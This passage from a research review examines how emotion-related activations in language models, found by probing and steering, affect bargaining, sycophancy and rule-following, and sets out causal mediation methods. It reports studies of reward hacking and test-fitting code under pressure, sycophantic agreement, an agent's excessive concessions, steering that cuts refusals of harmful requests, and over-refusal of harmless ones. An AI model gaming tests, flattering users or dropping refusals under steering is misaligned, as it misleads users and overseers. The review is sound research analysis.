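### A more cooperative buyer on Craigslist

None of the seven games involves a conversation about price. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) steered a model while it haggled, using a method they call STAR. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model played the buyer and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model played the seller. The negotiations began from real Craigslist bargaining dialogues, selected so that the seller had already lowered the price at least once.

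To decide where to steer, they used attribution patching, a quick estimate of what activation patching would find. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every activation it replaces. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

estimated effect = (activation in the good run − activation in the bad run) × gradient

The gradient is how fast a score changes as the activation changes. If a number in the activation is 3 in the good run and 1 in the bad run, and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit, replacing the 1 with the 3 should raise the score by about 1. The score here was how strongly the model preferred a desired word to an undesired one. In one example, someone asks whether an item listed at $150 could go for $120, the reply begins "That's definitely", and the desired word is "possible".

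For counter-offers, this method identified the third of the model's 32 layers. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude, early layers responded mostly to individual words and later layers to their meaning in context. Steering this early may therefore affect word choice more than strategy. The example also tests whether a seller will agree to a lower price, but the researchers later steered the buyer.

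The vector Chebrolu and colleagues added represents a cooperative bargaining stance rather than an emotion. They computed it by subtracting activations for uncooperative counter-offers from those for cooperative ones. In the cooperative example, the buyer asks whether the seller would be open to "meeting somewhere around $70", while in the uncooperative one, the buyer offers $60 and refuses to go higher. The examples therefore differ by a $10 concession as well as in stance. The researchers also made a politeness vector by contrasting validating replies with dismissive ones, but they didn't use it in the bargaining runs, and it would in any case describe the speaker's manner rather than an emotion the speaker perceives in someone else.

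Steering changed the buyer's language a great deal but had a much smaller effect on the outcome. The share of replies with direct demands fell from 48% to 19%, while the share with thanks rose from 15% to 44% and the share with an apology rose from 8% to 31%. The table shows results for 5,155 negotiations in which the buyer made a single reply, with price changes measured against the price in the original dialogue.

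| Buyer | Agreement rate | Price change in the buyer's favour |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50% | −0.31% |
| Steered at every layer | 4.05% | +0.33% |
| Steered at the chosen layer | 4.20% | +0.52% |
| Prompted to be a skilled, polite negotiator | 4.08% | +0.40% |

None of the differences in agreement is statistically significant. The price difference between the unsteered buyer and the one steered at the chosen layer is significant, but it amounts to $1.66 on a $200 bicycle. The steered buyer did not do significantly better than the prompted one. In longer conversations, steering raised agreement from 4.80% to 6.64% and the price gain from 0.25% to 0.71%, but neither change was significant. These agreement rates are also hard to reconcile with an earlier trial on 100 dialogues, in which Chebrolu and colleagues chose the steering strength because it gave an agreement rate of 0.78.

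The seller was not steered, so steering the buyer could affect it only through the text of the buyer's messages. In the longer conversations, the seller was also instructed to make a sensible counter-offer to a polite buyer and to stay firm with a rude one. Even a large effect on price would therefore have been weak evidence about whether a model concedes more to a warm buyer without being told to.

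### Steering generosity instead

Directions that don't represent emotions can also change what a model gives away. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) computed a vector for altruism from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 50 moral dilemmas. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations when prompted to put others first and when prompted to look after itself.

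Steering with this vector made the model give more in the dictator game, in which it receives $100 and decides how much to give to a player who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 with it. Its offers in the ultimatum game rose too. The effect in the dictator game was far larger than any effect on money in the Craigslist experiment, perhaps because the vector came from examples of the behaviour that the game measures. Researchers who find that an emotion vector makes a seller more generous should check how much of that vector lies along a direction like this one.

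Steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish up to a point, but stronger steering made it offer more again. Very strong steering in either direction also made answers less coherent, and some switched between English and Chinese. As with altruism, subtracting an anger vector might not simply reverse the effect of adding it, so it might not produce a calm negotiator.

The model's words did not reliably match its choices. In a game where it had cost another player $100 and could pay compensation, the strongest altruism steering tripled how altruistic its answers sounded to a judge model but raised the payment by only half. With a forgiveness vector, words and choices moved in opposite directions in some games. After another player had betrayed its trust, for example, the steered model spoke of rebuilding confidence but sent less money, around $30. A study that scored a seller's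 concessions by how accommodating its replies sounded could therefore mistake a smaller concession for a larger one.

Sun and Zhang also come closest to steering what a model represents about the other party. They made a separate vector for the expectation that other people will be altruistic, and asked the model to predict how much the other player would give it. This vector changed the predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did, so the two are at least partly distinct. This is consistent with the separate directions for present and other speakers in Claude. However, they measured only the model's predictions, not whether its own offers changed as a result. The trust game could test this, since a model that predicts the recipient will be generous has a reason to send more.

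### Telling a model to be sad and steering it toward sadness

In *Deal Me Maybe*, buyers prompted to be angry nearly always left without a deal. Such a prompt may work because the model reasons about how an angry person should behave. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with steering on the same tasks, mainly in Qwen3 4B with its reasoning switched on. They prompted the model to pretend to feel an emotion, and derived the steering vectors from a public collection of online comments labelled by emotion.

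Prompting and steering produced different reasoning. A model prompted to be afraid discussed what "the user wants" and reasoned that a frightened person would avoid risk. A larger Qwen3 model steered toward fear wrote that it was shaking. It also lost track of a simple choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and kept asking whether it was supposed to pick the worse option. Some decisions that look emotional under steering may therefore result from confusion.

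Prompting usually had a stronger effect than steering, and the effects of steering were less reliable across tasks. When prompted with fear, the model almost never chose a gamble over a sure payment, however good the odds. When steered toward fear, it gambled less but still responded to the size of the prize, which is closer to how frightened people behave. In the ultimatum game, sadness and disgust made the model reject more unfair offers, as they do in people. Sadness also made it give more in the dictator game, so the same emotion can increase both giving and refusal.

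Tak and colleagues also asked the model for prices, which makes their experiment similar to the bicycle sale. The model named the lowest price it would accept for small items such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for them.

| Condition | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 |
| Sadness, by steering | $5.21 | $9.95 |
| Sadness, by prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 |
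| Disgust, by steering | $4.12 | $10.14 |
| Disgust, by prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 |

In people, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, while disgust lowers both. Prompting with disgust lowered both prices by almost 40%, matching the human pattern. Steering toward disgust instead raised the buying price by 29%. Steering toward sadness raised the buying price by 26% and left the selling price almost unchanged. Because two quite different emotions raised the buying price by nearly the same amount, the increase could come from steering itself rather than from either emotion. Given what random vectors did in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, this experiment also needs random vectors as a control.

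Without steering, the model would also sell a mug for less than it would pay for one, whereas people usually demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful makes models name a fair price rather than the one that serves them best. If so, the model would have little reason to hold out for a better price in a negotiation, whatever emotion it represents. Tak and colleagues leave bargaining itself for future work.

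Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, offer better evidence that emotion-related directions differ from random ones, although none of their tasks involves another party. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They gave Qwen3 8B the same task with different emotion labels and identified features that changed, obtaining one set each for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They then steered the model along each set in steps, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

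Performance often peaked at a moderate setting. In multi-step tasks, slightly negative valence, slightly raised arousal and slightly raised dominance gave the highest success rates, between 16% and 28% above neutral. Picking the best of several settings exaggerates such gains, because one of them will usually beat neutral by luck. The control on a logic test is more convincing, since moving the valence features through their range made performance vary by 34.1% of its average, compared with 3.4% for randomly chosen features.

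These results, like the blackmail experiment on Claude, are a reason to try several steering strengths in bargaining studies. Dominance, the feeling of being in control, is also worth testing separately. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, but an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one, and that feeling may affect whether someone holds out on a price more than unpleasantness or intensity does.

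### Nobody has steered the buyer's anger

These experiments support the claim that changing emotion-related activations can change whether a small model accepts an offer or what it will pay, and in some models the changes resemble those in people. But none of the experiments changed how a model represented its counterpart's emotion during a negotiation, so they don't test whether a model's representation of a buyer's anger affects its concessions. The vectors came from people's accounts of events in their own lives, comments expressing the writer's emotion, emotion labels assigned to the model, or a speaker's manner. Sun and Zhang's expectation vectors do concern the other player, but they represent altruism and forgiveness rather than emotions.

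The emotion vectors may have changed more than the model's own emotion. Lin et al. and Tak et al. added them at every token, including the words that describe the situation and any other player. A model that rejects an unfair split after anger steering might represent itself as angry or the proposer as hostile. Steering only the tokens of the model's reply would reduce this ambiguity.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with an other-speaker anger vector, which made it apologise to a user who had only said hello. They did not test whether the vector changes a price. Someone could give the model, acting as a seller, the neutral $150 offer for the bicycle and steer its reply in separate runs with that vector, the present-speaker anger vector and a random vector of the same length. If the model behaves as people do, the other-speaker vector should bring the price below the usual $185, and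 the present-speaker vector should keep it at $185 or above. If all three vectors move the price by the same amount in the same direction, the cause is probably steering in general rather than anger.

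## Do emotion representations affect whether a model holds to facts and rules under pressure?

If an angry customer insists that a 56 cm bicycle frame measures 54 cm, or demands a refund that company policy forbids, conceding is a mistake that researchers can count. By contrast, a seller who drops a price from $185 to $165 may lose money but hasn't said anything false. Researchers also have to account for cases where the angry customer is right. Most of this research concerns sycophancy, and it suggests that emotional wording has less influence than the demands, permissions and claims that often come with it.

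### Upset users who don't say what they want

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before test questions on mathematics, medicine, reading and everyday reasoning, without changing the questions. One angry sentence was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

Adding an emotional sentence hardly changed accuracy on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.97% without one, 94.77% after an angry one and 95.42% after a sad one. The largest fall for any of four models was 1.8 percentage points, whereas paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy by up to about 8 points. On medical questions, changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference. Effects were larger on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

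These users never say which answer they want, so the model has nothing to concede. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models statements and disputes in which the user has a side. Some were unsupported claims, such as a writer's certainty that her partner takes her for granted. Others were posts from people who had asked a forum whether they behaved badly and been told that they had. The researchers presented each item neutrally and with seven added cues, including distress and a plea for reassurance.

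| Added cue | Change in agreement with unsupported claims | Change in siding with the person at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for reassurance | +22.4 points | +15.3 points |
| Expresses distress | −0.8 points | +5.2 points |
| Asks for an independent judgement | −19.6 points | −4.2 points |

With two other wordings of the distress cue, the average changes were +1.4 and +6.1 points. Distress therefore had a small effect on moral judgements and no clear effect on the unsupported claims. Asking for reassurance had a much larger effect, but that cue also reveals which answer the user hopes to hear.

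The models in these tests had not yet taken a position, so the results show how framing affects a first answer, not how a model gives up a position it has already taken.

### Permission to cheat

Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, tested whether a small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, would keep to the rules of four impossible programming tasks. One task was to add up any list in a fixed amount of time without using a loop or the built-in sum function. After the model's first attempt, a follow-up message gave the test results in one of eight tones, with 20 runs per tone.

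| Follow-up message | Replies with shortcut words | Replies with honesty words | Programs that passed every hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Shame | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Pressure | 11 | 0 | 5 |

The "pressure" message stands out, but it also told the model "a narrow shortcut is acceptable". The urgent message described an outage that was hurting users, and the approval message said senior leaders were watching. Usman concludes that explicit permission to take a shortcut matters more than stress.

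The word counts exaggerate even that difference. A program counted phrases such as "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests" as signs of cheating, and "general case" as a sign of honesty. The first two appear in the pressure message and the third in the calm message, so a model would have scored as dishonest for merely repeating the pressure message and honest for repeating the calm one. A stricter measure is the number of programs that passed all the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, which suggests that they were written to fit the visible tests. This happened in three runs after the pressure message, one after the approval message and none after the others.

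The last column may better show whether the model followed the rules. No program can meet the stated constraints, so one that passes every hidden test has almost certainly broken them, for example by using a forbidden loop. Nine programs passed every hidden test after the approval message, and only one did after the calm message. Emotion may not explain the difference, because only the calm message said that the task was impossible. A fairer comparison would include that fact in both messages.

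Usman also compared the model's activations across the eight tones. The directions for approval and urgency were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.957), although the messages had little in common. Urgency moved the activations furthest from the calm condition and pressure moved them least, so the size of the internal change didn't predict how often shortcut words appeared. Steering with the pressure direction raised the probability of choosing a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a larger version of the model but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in the small one. With only four test questions, either change could be noise. The evidence from Claude is stronger, since steering it toward "desperate" increased reward hacking without any change in the wording.

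### A justified complaint

Sometimes the upset person has a valid complaint. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had named several researchers in a public post without their consent. When one of them complained, the agent apologised and offered to remove his name. He rejected each remedy as inadequate and asked for a larger one. The agent deleted the researchers' details from its stored memory and eventually agreed to leave the shared server, which would have made it useless to everyone else. It refused to erase its entire memory file, and it stayed on the server only because its owner stepped in.

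Shapira and colleagues attribute the agent's behaviour partly to training that rewards responsiveness to distress, and think the guilt worked because the original wrong was real. This was a single conversation with no calm version for comparison, so it can't show how much the guilt contributed. Persistence alone might have led to the same concessions. The conversation does show that counting concessions isn't enough, because removing the name was a proper response to a valid complaint and agreeing to leave the server was not.

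### Yielding to the right people

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this difference in seven models. They asked each model questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics, and kept the ones it answered consistently. A simulated user then disputed the answers, arguing for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The wording of the pressure was the same in both cases.

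This gives two concession rates. The hit rate H is how often the model concedes when the user is right, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it concedes when the user is wrong. The researchers combined them using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions made under uncertainty:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The measure d′ is how well the model distinguishes correction from manipulation. The measure c is its general tendency not to concede, and is negative for a model that concedes easily.

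Suppose two support agents each deal with 200 customers who dispute a bicycle's frame size, and half of the customers are right.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, told to be firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes when the customer is right | 90% | 55% | 20% |
| Concedes when the customer is wrong | 10% | 45% | 14% |
| Concedes overall | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.56 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reluctance, c | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

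Agents A and B concede equally often, but A mostly concedes to customers who are right, while B is close to guessing. Telling B to be firm cuts its mistaken concessions from 45% to 14%, but B is no better at judging who is right and now refuses 80% of valid corrections. A test in which the customer is always wrong would show only the drop in mistaken concessions, which looks like a great improvement.

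The real models differed just as much. The two GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, conceded to a wrong user at most 25% of the time and had d′ values between 1.5 and 1.8. The three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 conceded more readily and had d′ values below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers in 96% to 100% of conversations, but changed only 4% of correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check. It also accepted nearly every valid correction, so it would have ranked among the best if the test had included only valid corrections.

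Five of the seven models conceded more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling whether the user was right. This happened even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so recognising the real ones could have helped.

Basta and colleagues varied how strongly the user pressed, but didn't test emotion. Four people rated how much pressure each statement put on the recipient. Stronger statements made one model concede more and both GPT-6 models concede less, and had no clear effect on the other four. Models that conceded usually did so at the first challenge. If anger works mainly by making a message more forceful, these results suggest it may add little.

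In another test, the models were told to change an answer only when a fresh check or verifiable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also reduced its concessions to right users from 99% to 38%. Of the three models, only Llama got better at distinguishing right users from wrong ones, and part of that gain came from its having conceded to almost everyone without the instruction.

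A second study tested whether models would follow a rule that a support agent could change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five models, including Llama, never made an unauthorised change in 960 conversations each. Ministral 3B made one in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those 58 came after the customer claimed some authority. A model that gives up facts easily may therefore still follow a rule, perhaps because the system message gave it something definite to check, whereas it had to rely on its own knowledge for the factual questions.

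This design would suit a study of anger. Each disagreement could be written in a calm and an angry version, with the angry customers right exactly half the time. Anger would then be unrelated to who was right, and a careful agent should have the same d′ and c for both versions. If anger lowered c but did not change d′, it would be making the agent more willing to concede whether or not the customer was right.

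### Warmer models agree more

Experiments on activations have mostly used simpler measures of sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on messages in which users made unlikely claims, such as having found a cure for ageing. Claude rarely endorsed these claims outright, but it sometimes encouraged the user or failed to disagree clearly. The "loving" vector was consistently active on those parts of its replies and became less active when Claude began to disagree.

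Steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic. Steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher, meaning needlessly critical or negative. Steering it toward "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, but the effect on sycophancy depended on how strong the steering was.

In one test, a user believes that his paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting to test the idea. Steered toward "loving", it called the paintings a gift and advised him to paint hopeful scenes. Steered away from "loving", it raised much the same doubts as it had without steering, but more bluntly. Steered away from "calm", it swore, told him that he was having a breakdown and demanded in capital letters that he see a psychiatrist. The last two replies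 would both count as less sycophantic, but only the one steered away from "loving" would be much use to the user.

The harshness matters for anyone who hopes to use steering as a defence, but steering may not always cause it. An informal experiment steered Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B toward a combination of "happy", "loving" and "proud". Sycophancy rose in both models, from about 20% in Qwen and 17% in Gemma. Steering away from these emotions made Qwen harsh at high strengths but didn't make Gemma harsh at any strength tested.

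The same experiment tested whether warmth raises sycophancy because it overlaps with a wish to please. A vector for approval-seeking and people-pleasing raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. Without the part it shares with the positive emotions, this vector no longer raised sycophancy in either model. In Qwen the rate was then about 18%, so close to the starting rate that the remaining vector may have had no effect. The positive vector still raised sycophancy without the part it shares with people-pleasing. The shared warmth therefore seems to matter more than the wish to please, at least as these vectors separate the two.

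In another version, the user responded to Qwen's first answer with mild frustration and no new evidence. Qwen was more sycophantic than after a single message, and steering had much the same effects. There was no calm objection for comparison, so the increase could have come from the repetition of the claim rather than the frustration.

As in the bargaining experiments, this steering targeted the model's own emotional tone, not its representation of the user's emotion. A user's distress could still have an indirect effect, because Claude's "loving" reading was high just before it replied, even to angry and frightened users. If distress makes the model warmer, and warmth makes it agree, an upset user could win a concession without the model treating the distress as a reason to concede.

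### Arousal and the words for yes and no

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that arousal also affects agreement. They computed vectors for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B from texts that people had labelled by emotion, and asked the model to rate each emotion's valence and arousal. They then found the directions that best matched those ratings and made the arousal direction perpendicular to the valence direction. Moving along the arousal direction should therefore change how intense the model is without changing how pleasant it is.

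Steering the model toward higher arousal made it refuse less. It refused 86.5% of a set of harmful requests without steering, 59.5% with arousal moderately raised, and 93.5% with arousal lowered by the same amount. Stronger steering produced larger changes, including a refusal rate of 5%, but between 29% and 71% of the outputs at that strength were abnormal. Steering along nine random directions had almost no effect.

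Lowering arousal also made the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. In one set of such requests, refusals rose from 8% to 86% at the strongest setting. In Basta and colleagues' terms, arousal changed how reluctant the model was to comply with anyone, and there is no sign that it helped the model tell bad requests from good ones.

The sycophancy tests were multiple-choice questions in which the user states an opinion first. Sycophancy was the share of answers that matched it.

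| Questions | Arousal lowered | No steering | Arousal raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 61% | 78% | 84% |
| Philosophy | 65% | 69% | 71% |

On a third set, about language research, lowering arousal reduced agreement from 97% to 84%. Raising arousal added only a few points, so most of the effect came from lowering it. Valence had a less regular effect. On these questions, agreement fell whether the researchers made the model more positive or more negative.

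Sun and colleagues explain these results through the words that begin a reply. In Llama, 77.1% of refusals began with "I can't" and no compliant reply did, while compliant replies often began with "Here" or "Yes". If the arousal direction makes refusal openings less likely and compliant openings more likely, the model will start to comply, and it tends to continue as it began. The researchers call this lexical mediation. Raising arousal lowered the average probability of a refusal word at the start from 89.6% to 65.4%, which closely matches the fall in refusals.

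They then tested whether refusal depends on these words. They recorded the model's scores for 21 typical words at the start of each reply and held those scores fixed for the rest of it, so the model could no longer make "can't" more likely as a refusal developed.

| | Scores free to change | Scores held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% refused | 26.0% refused |
| Arousal slightly lowered | 90.0% refused | 44.0% refused |

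Holding the scores of 21 random words fixed changed nothing, so the chosen words do matter for refusal. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the steering effect collapses when the chosen words' scores are fixed, but they report a larger effect in that case. Steering raised refusals by 18 points when the scores were fixed, compared with 3.5 points when they could change. This may be because the researchers recorded the fixed scores after steering had already altered them. Blocking the proposed route through these words would require fixing their scores at the values from the unsteered model.

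The explanation has two other gaps. First, the reported averages for refusal and compliance words differ more in valence than in arousal, yet arousal affected refusal more consistently. Second, the sycophancy questions were multiple choice, so "I can't" and "Here" have no obvious role in the answers. Lexical mediation is a plausible explanation for why higher arousal leads a model to break a rule, but the experiments don't establish that it also explains why a model agrees with someone's politics.

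In one of the study's tests, adding negative emotional sentences to requests shifted Llama's activations toward lower valence and lower arousal, and the sentence that shifted them most increased refusals by 30%. A distressed or hostile message might therefore make a model less willing to comply. The researchers did not check whether reversing this shift would return refusals to normal.

### Several ways to agree

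A model might agree with a user because it is being warm, flattering them or avoiding an argument. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, wrote a persona for each of these reasons and gave the personas to Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations involving social pressure. A probe identified the persona perfectly from the model's activations, while a judge model that saw only the replies identified it just 57.8% of the time.

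Part of that result was inevitable, because each persona had its own instructions, which a probe could have detected. The researchers therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations each designed to invite one kind of agreement. Probes still reached 96.7%, though the researchers acknowledge that the probes could have been detecting the type of situation.

Different kinds of pressure also moved activations along different directions. Flattery mostly moved them along the directions for ingratiating agreement, while pressure from a group that already agreed moved them along the directions for warm and conflict-avoiding agreement. A model might give a refund to both a grieving customer and one who threatens a bad review, and different internal states might lead to similar replies.

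The strongest direction was still nearly the same for all three kinds of agreement, which may be why a single steering vector can raise or lower sycophancy in general. Adding each kind's specific directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift for flattery and 86% for warmth, but only 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from a run in which the model was already sycophantic changed less than 7% of the effect. So the directions can produce agreement, but agreement apparently doesn't depend on them. Adding warmth or arousal in the Claude and Llama steering experiments may therefore have produced agreement through a different mechanism than pressure from real users does.

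Models can also represent sycophancy about facts separately from sycophancy about opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that the two vectors were similar in a Gemma model, with a cosine of 0.84, but slightly opposed in a Llama model, at −0.11. In the Llama model, the opinion vector could change opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19.

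### Why calm and arousal can both raise agreement

If calm makes Claude more sycophantic and arousal makes Llama more sycophantic, the two findings seem to contradict each other, because calm is a low-arousal emotion. But the experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Calm raises sycophancy | Arousal raises sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Sofroniew and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
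| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Vector | "Calm", which is pleasant as well as low in arousal | Arousal, at right angles to valence |
| Test | Written replies, many to implausible claims | Multiple-choice questions about opinions |

The difference between the vectors may be enough to explain the conflict. Steering toward calm makes a model more pleasant as well as less intense. Suppose that agreement rises by 10 points for each unit of valence and by 4 points for each unit of arousal, and that the calm vector adds 0.8 units of valence and removes 0.6 units of arousal. The change in agreement is then:

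(10 × 0.8) + (4 × −0.6) = 8 − 2.4 = +5.6 points

Calm raises agreement in this example even though lower arousal alone reduces it. This fits the finding that "happy" and "loving", which are also pleasant, make Claude more sycophantic. It might also help explain the mixed effects of "angry" and "afraid", which are unpleasant but intense. But valence had no consistent effect on agreement in Llama, so an explanation based on valence works only if valence matters more in Claude or when the model writes a full reply.

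The form of the test probably matters. A written reply to the man with the prophetic paintings can be gentle or blunt, and a warm reply can easily become an endorsement, whereas a multiple-choice answer has no tone. Steering can also make a model favour a particular answer letter, whatever the letter stands for. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found this bias in two-option sycophancy tests. The bias disappeared when the researchers steered only the assistant's turn. Steering then had a small effect on sycophancy in two of the three models and no effect in the expected direction in the third. Sun and colleagues steered at every token, including the question and its options, so their results need to be checked for the same bias.

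The low end of the arousal direction may not represent calm. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama upward, the arousal of its writing rose by 0.50 on a five-point scale. Steering downward lowered it by only 0.16 and had a much clearer effect on refusal. The model might therefore agree less because it is more inclined to say no, not because it is calmer.

Evidence from Anthropic's training of Claude is inconclusive. The finished assistant responded more bluntly to flattery than the version trained only to predict text, but valence and arousal had both fallen, so either could explain the change. Readings for playful and enthusiastic emotions fell, while those for gloomy and reflective ones rose. When a user called it the wisest AI he had ever met, the earlier version sounded flattered, and the finished one said that such praise made it uncomfortable.

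A direct test would be to split Claude's calm vector into valence and arousal parts, steer with each separately, and give the model both kinds of question. If pleasantness is responsible, the valence part should raise sycophancy in the written replies, and the low-arousal part should lower it or leave it unchanged. If the low-arousal part also raises sycophancy, Claude and Llama really differ.

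## Do these representations carry the effect of a counterpart's emotion to the concession?

Suppose a study of a bicycle-selling model finds that an anger probe scores higher when the buyer is angry, and that adding an anger vector makes the model cut its price. These results wouldn't establish that the buyer's anger lowers the price through the anger representation, because both could hold even if the representation had no effect on the price in ordinary sales. For example, an angry message might raise the probe's reading from 2 to 4, while the researchers steered it to 50 and the price changes only when the reading is at least 20.

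In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims into three kinds: association, intervention and counterfactual. Probing can show an association, such as whether high anger readings go with low prices. Steering tests an intervention, such as whether changing the reading changes the price. Mediation is a counterfactual claim, about whether this seller would have held its price if the reading had stayed neutral while the buyer raged. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported, partly because words such as "encodes" and "mediates" suggest more than a probe or a patch can show.

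### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the formal tools for this problem to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Their example is a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the illness. The drug therefore affects the illness both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin.

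Doctors can isolate a drug's direct effect by keeping everyone's aspirin intake the same. The indirect effect is harder to isolate because there is nothing they can hold constant that would block only the direct route. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines it as the change in a patient's outcome when he stays off the drug but takes the aspirin he would have taken on it.

For a negotiation, let C(message, reading) be the seller's average price cut when it receives a given message and its internal reading of the buyer's emotion has the value that goes with a given message. The effects are then:

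total effect = C(angry, angry) − C(neutral, neutral)

direct effect = C(angry, neutral) − C(neutral, neutral)

indirect effect = C(neutral, angry) − C(neutral, neutral)

The mixed cases never occur in an ordinary conversation, but researchers can create them by patching. Vig and colleagues did this to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model gave "he" about 0.14 times the probability of "she" after "The nurse said that", and 13.1 times after "The man said that". The researchers patched parts of the model from one sentence into the other to measure how much of this change ran through each part. They divided each effect by the starting ratio, but plain differences are easier to follow when the outcome is in dollars.

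Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can run a model on the same case both with and without the treatment, which they can't do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious and argue that a claim about what would have happened also needs an account of what stays fixed. Rerunning the model shows exactly what it does after a particular edit, but it is a further assumption that the edited model represents the same seller failing to register the anger.

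### A worked example

In this invented example, a model selling a bicycle cuts its price by $6 for a neutral buyer and by $14 for an angry buyer who makes the same offer. When the experimenter patches the emotion reading from the neutral run into the angry run, the cut is $9. When the experimenter patches the angry reading into the neutral run, the cut is $10.

| | Neutral emotion reading | Angry emotion reading |
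|---|---|---|
| **Neutral message** | $6 | $10 |
| **Angry message** | $9 | $14 |

The total effect is 14 − 6 = $8, the direct effect is 9 − 6 = $3 and the indirect effect is 10 − 6 = $4.

The direct and indirect effects add up to $7, which leaves $1 of the total unexplained. That dollar appears only when the angry message and the angry reading occur together. The reading might make the seller give more weight to a threat to leave, which only the angry message contains. Changing the reading adds $4 (10 − 6) when the message is neutral and $5 (14 − 9) when it is angry. Vig and colleagues show that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if those two differences are equal. The differences were nearly equal in GPT-2, which surprised the researchers because the model is highly nonlinear. There is no particular reason to expect the same in a negotiation.

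The share of the effect that the representation carries depends on which run the experimenter edits. The representation produces $4 of the $8 effect (50%) by itself, and removing it from the run with a real angry buyer eliminates $5 of the concession (62.5%). A study should report both figures.

A total effect of zero wouldn't rule out mediation. In the EASI theory, a buyer's anger can win a concession by suggesting that the buyer has a low limit, or lose one by offending the seller. If one route adds $4 to the seller's price cut and the other removes $4, the anger doesn't change the price, even though the seller's representation of it may have substantial effects that cancel out.

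### What exactly should researchers patch?

"The reading" here means the part of an activation that lies along the emotion vector. For the buyer's anger during the seller's reply, that should be the other-speaker vector. If v is that vector scaled to length 1, the experimenter replaces each activation x in the angry run with:

new x = x + [(x from the neutral run − x) · v] v

If the reading is 6 in the angry run and 1 in the neutral run, the intervention subtracts 5 units along v and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Unlike steering, it never pushes the reading beyond a value the model produced by itself.

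Patching one layer may still not block the effect, because later layers can attend to the angry message and compute the anger again. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found something similar on two simple language tasks. Patching in the correct activation at every remaining layer always produced the right answer, while patching it in at one layer gave less than 2% of the benefit. If a negotiation study patched a single layer and saw no change in price, that would be very weak evidence that the representation doesn't carry the effect.

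Vig and colleagues also found that the effect depends on how many neurons are patched at once. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching every neuron together produced an effect of 112.3, while the effects of patching them one at a time added up to 4.0. Emotion directions may behave similarly. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that removing the whole space spanned by six emotion vectors reduced a model's ability to recognise emotions more than removing a single direction did, but didn't eliminate it.

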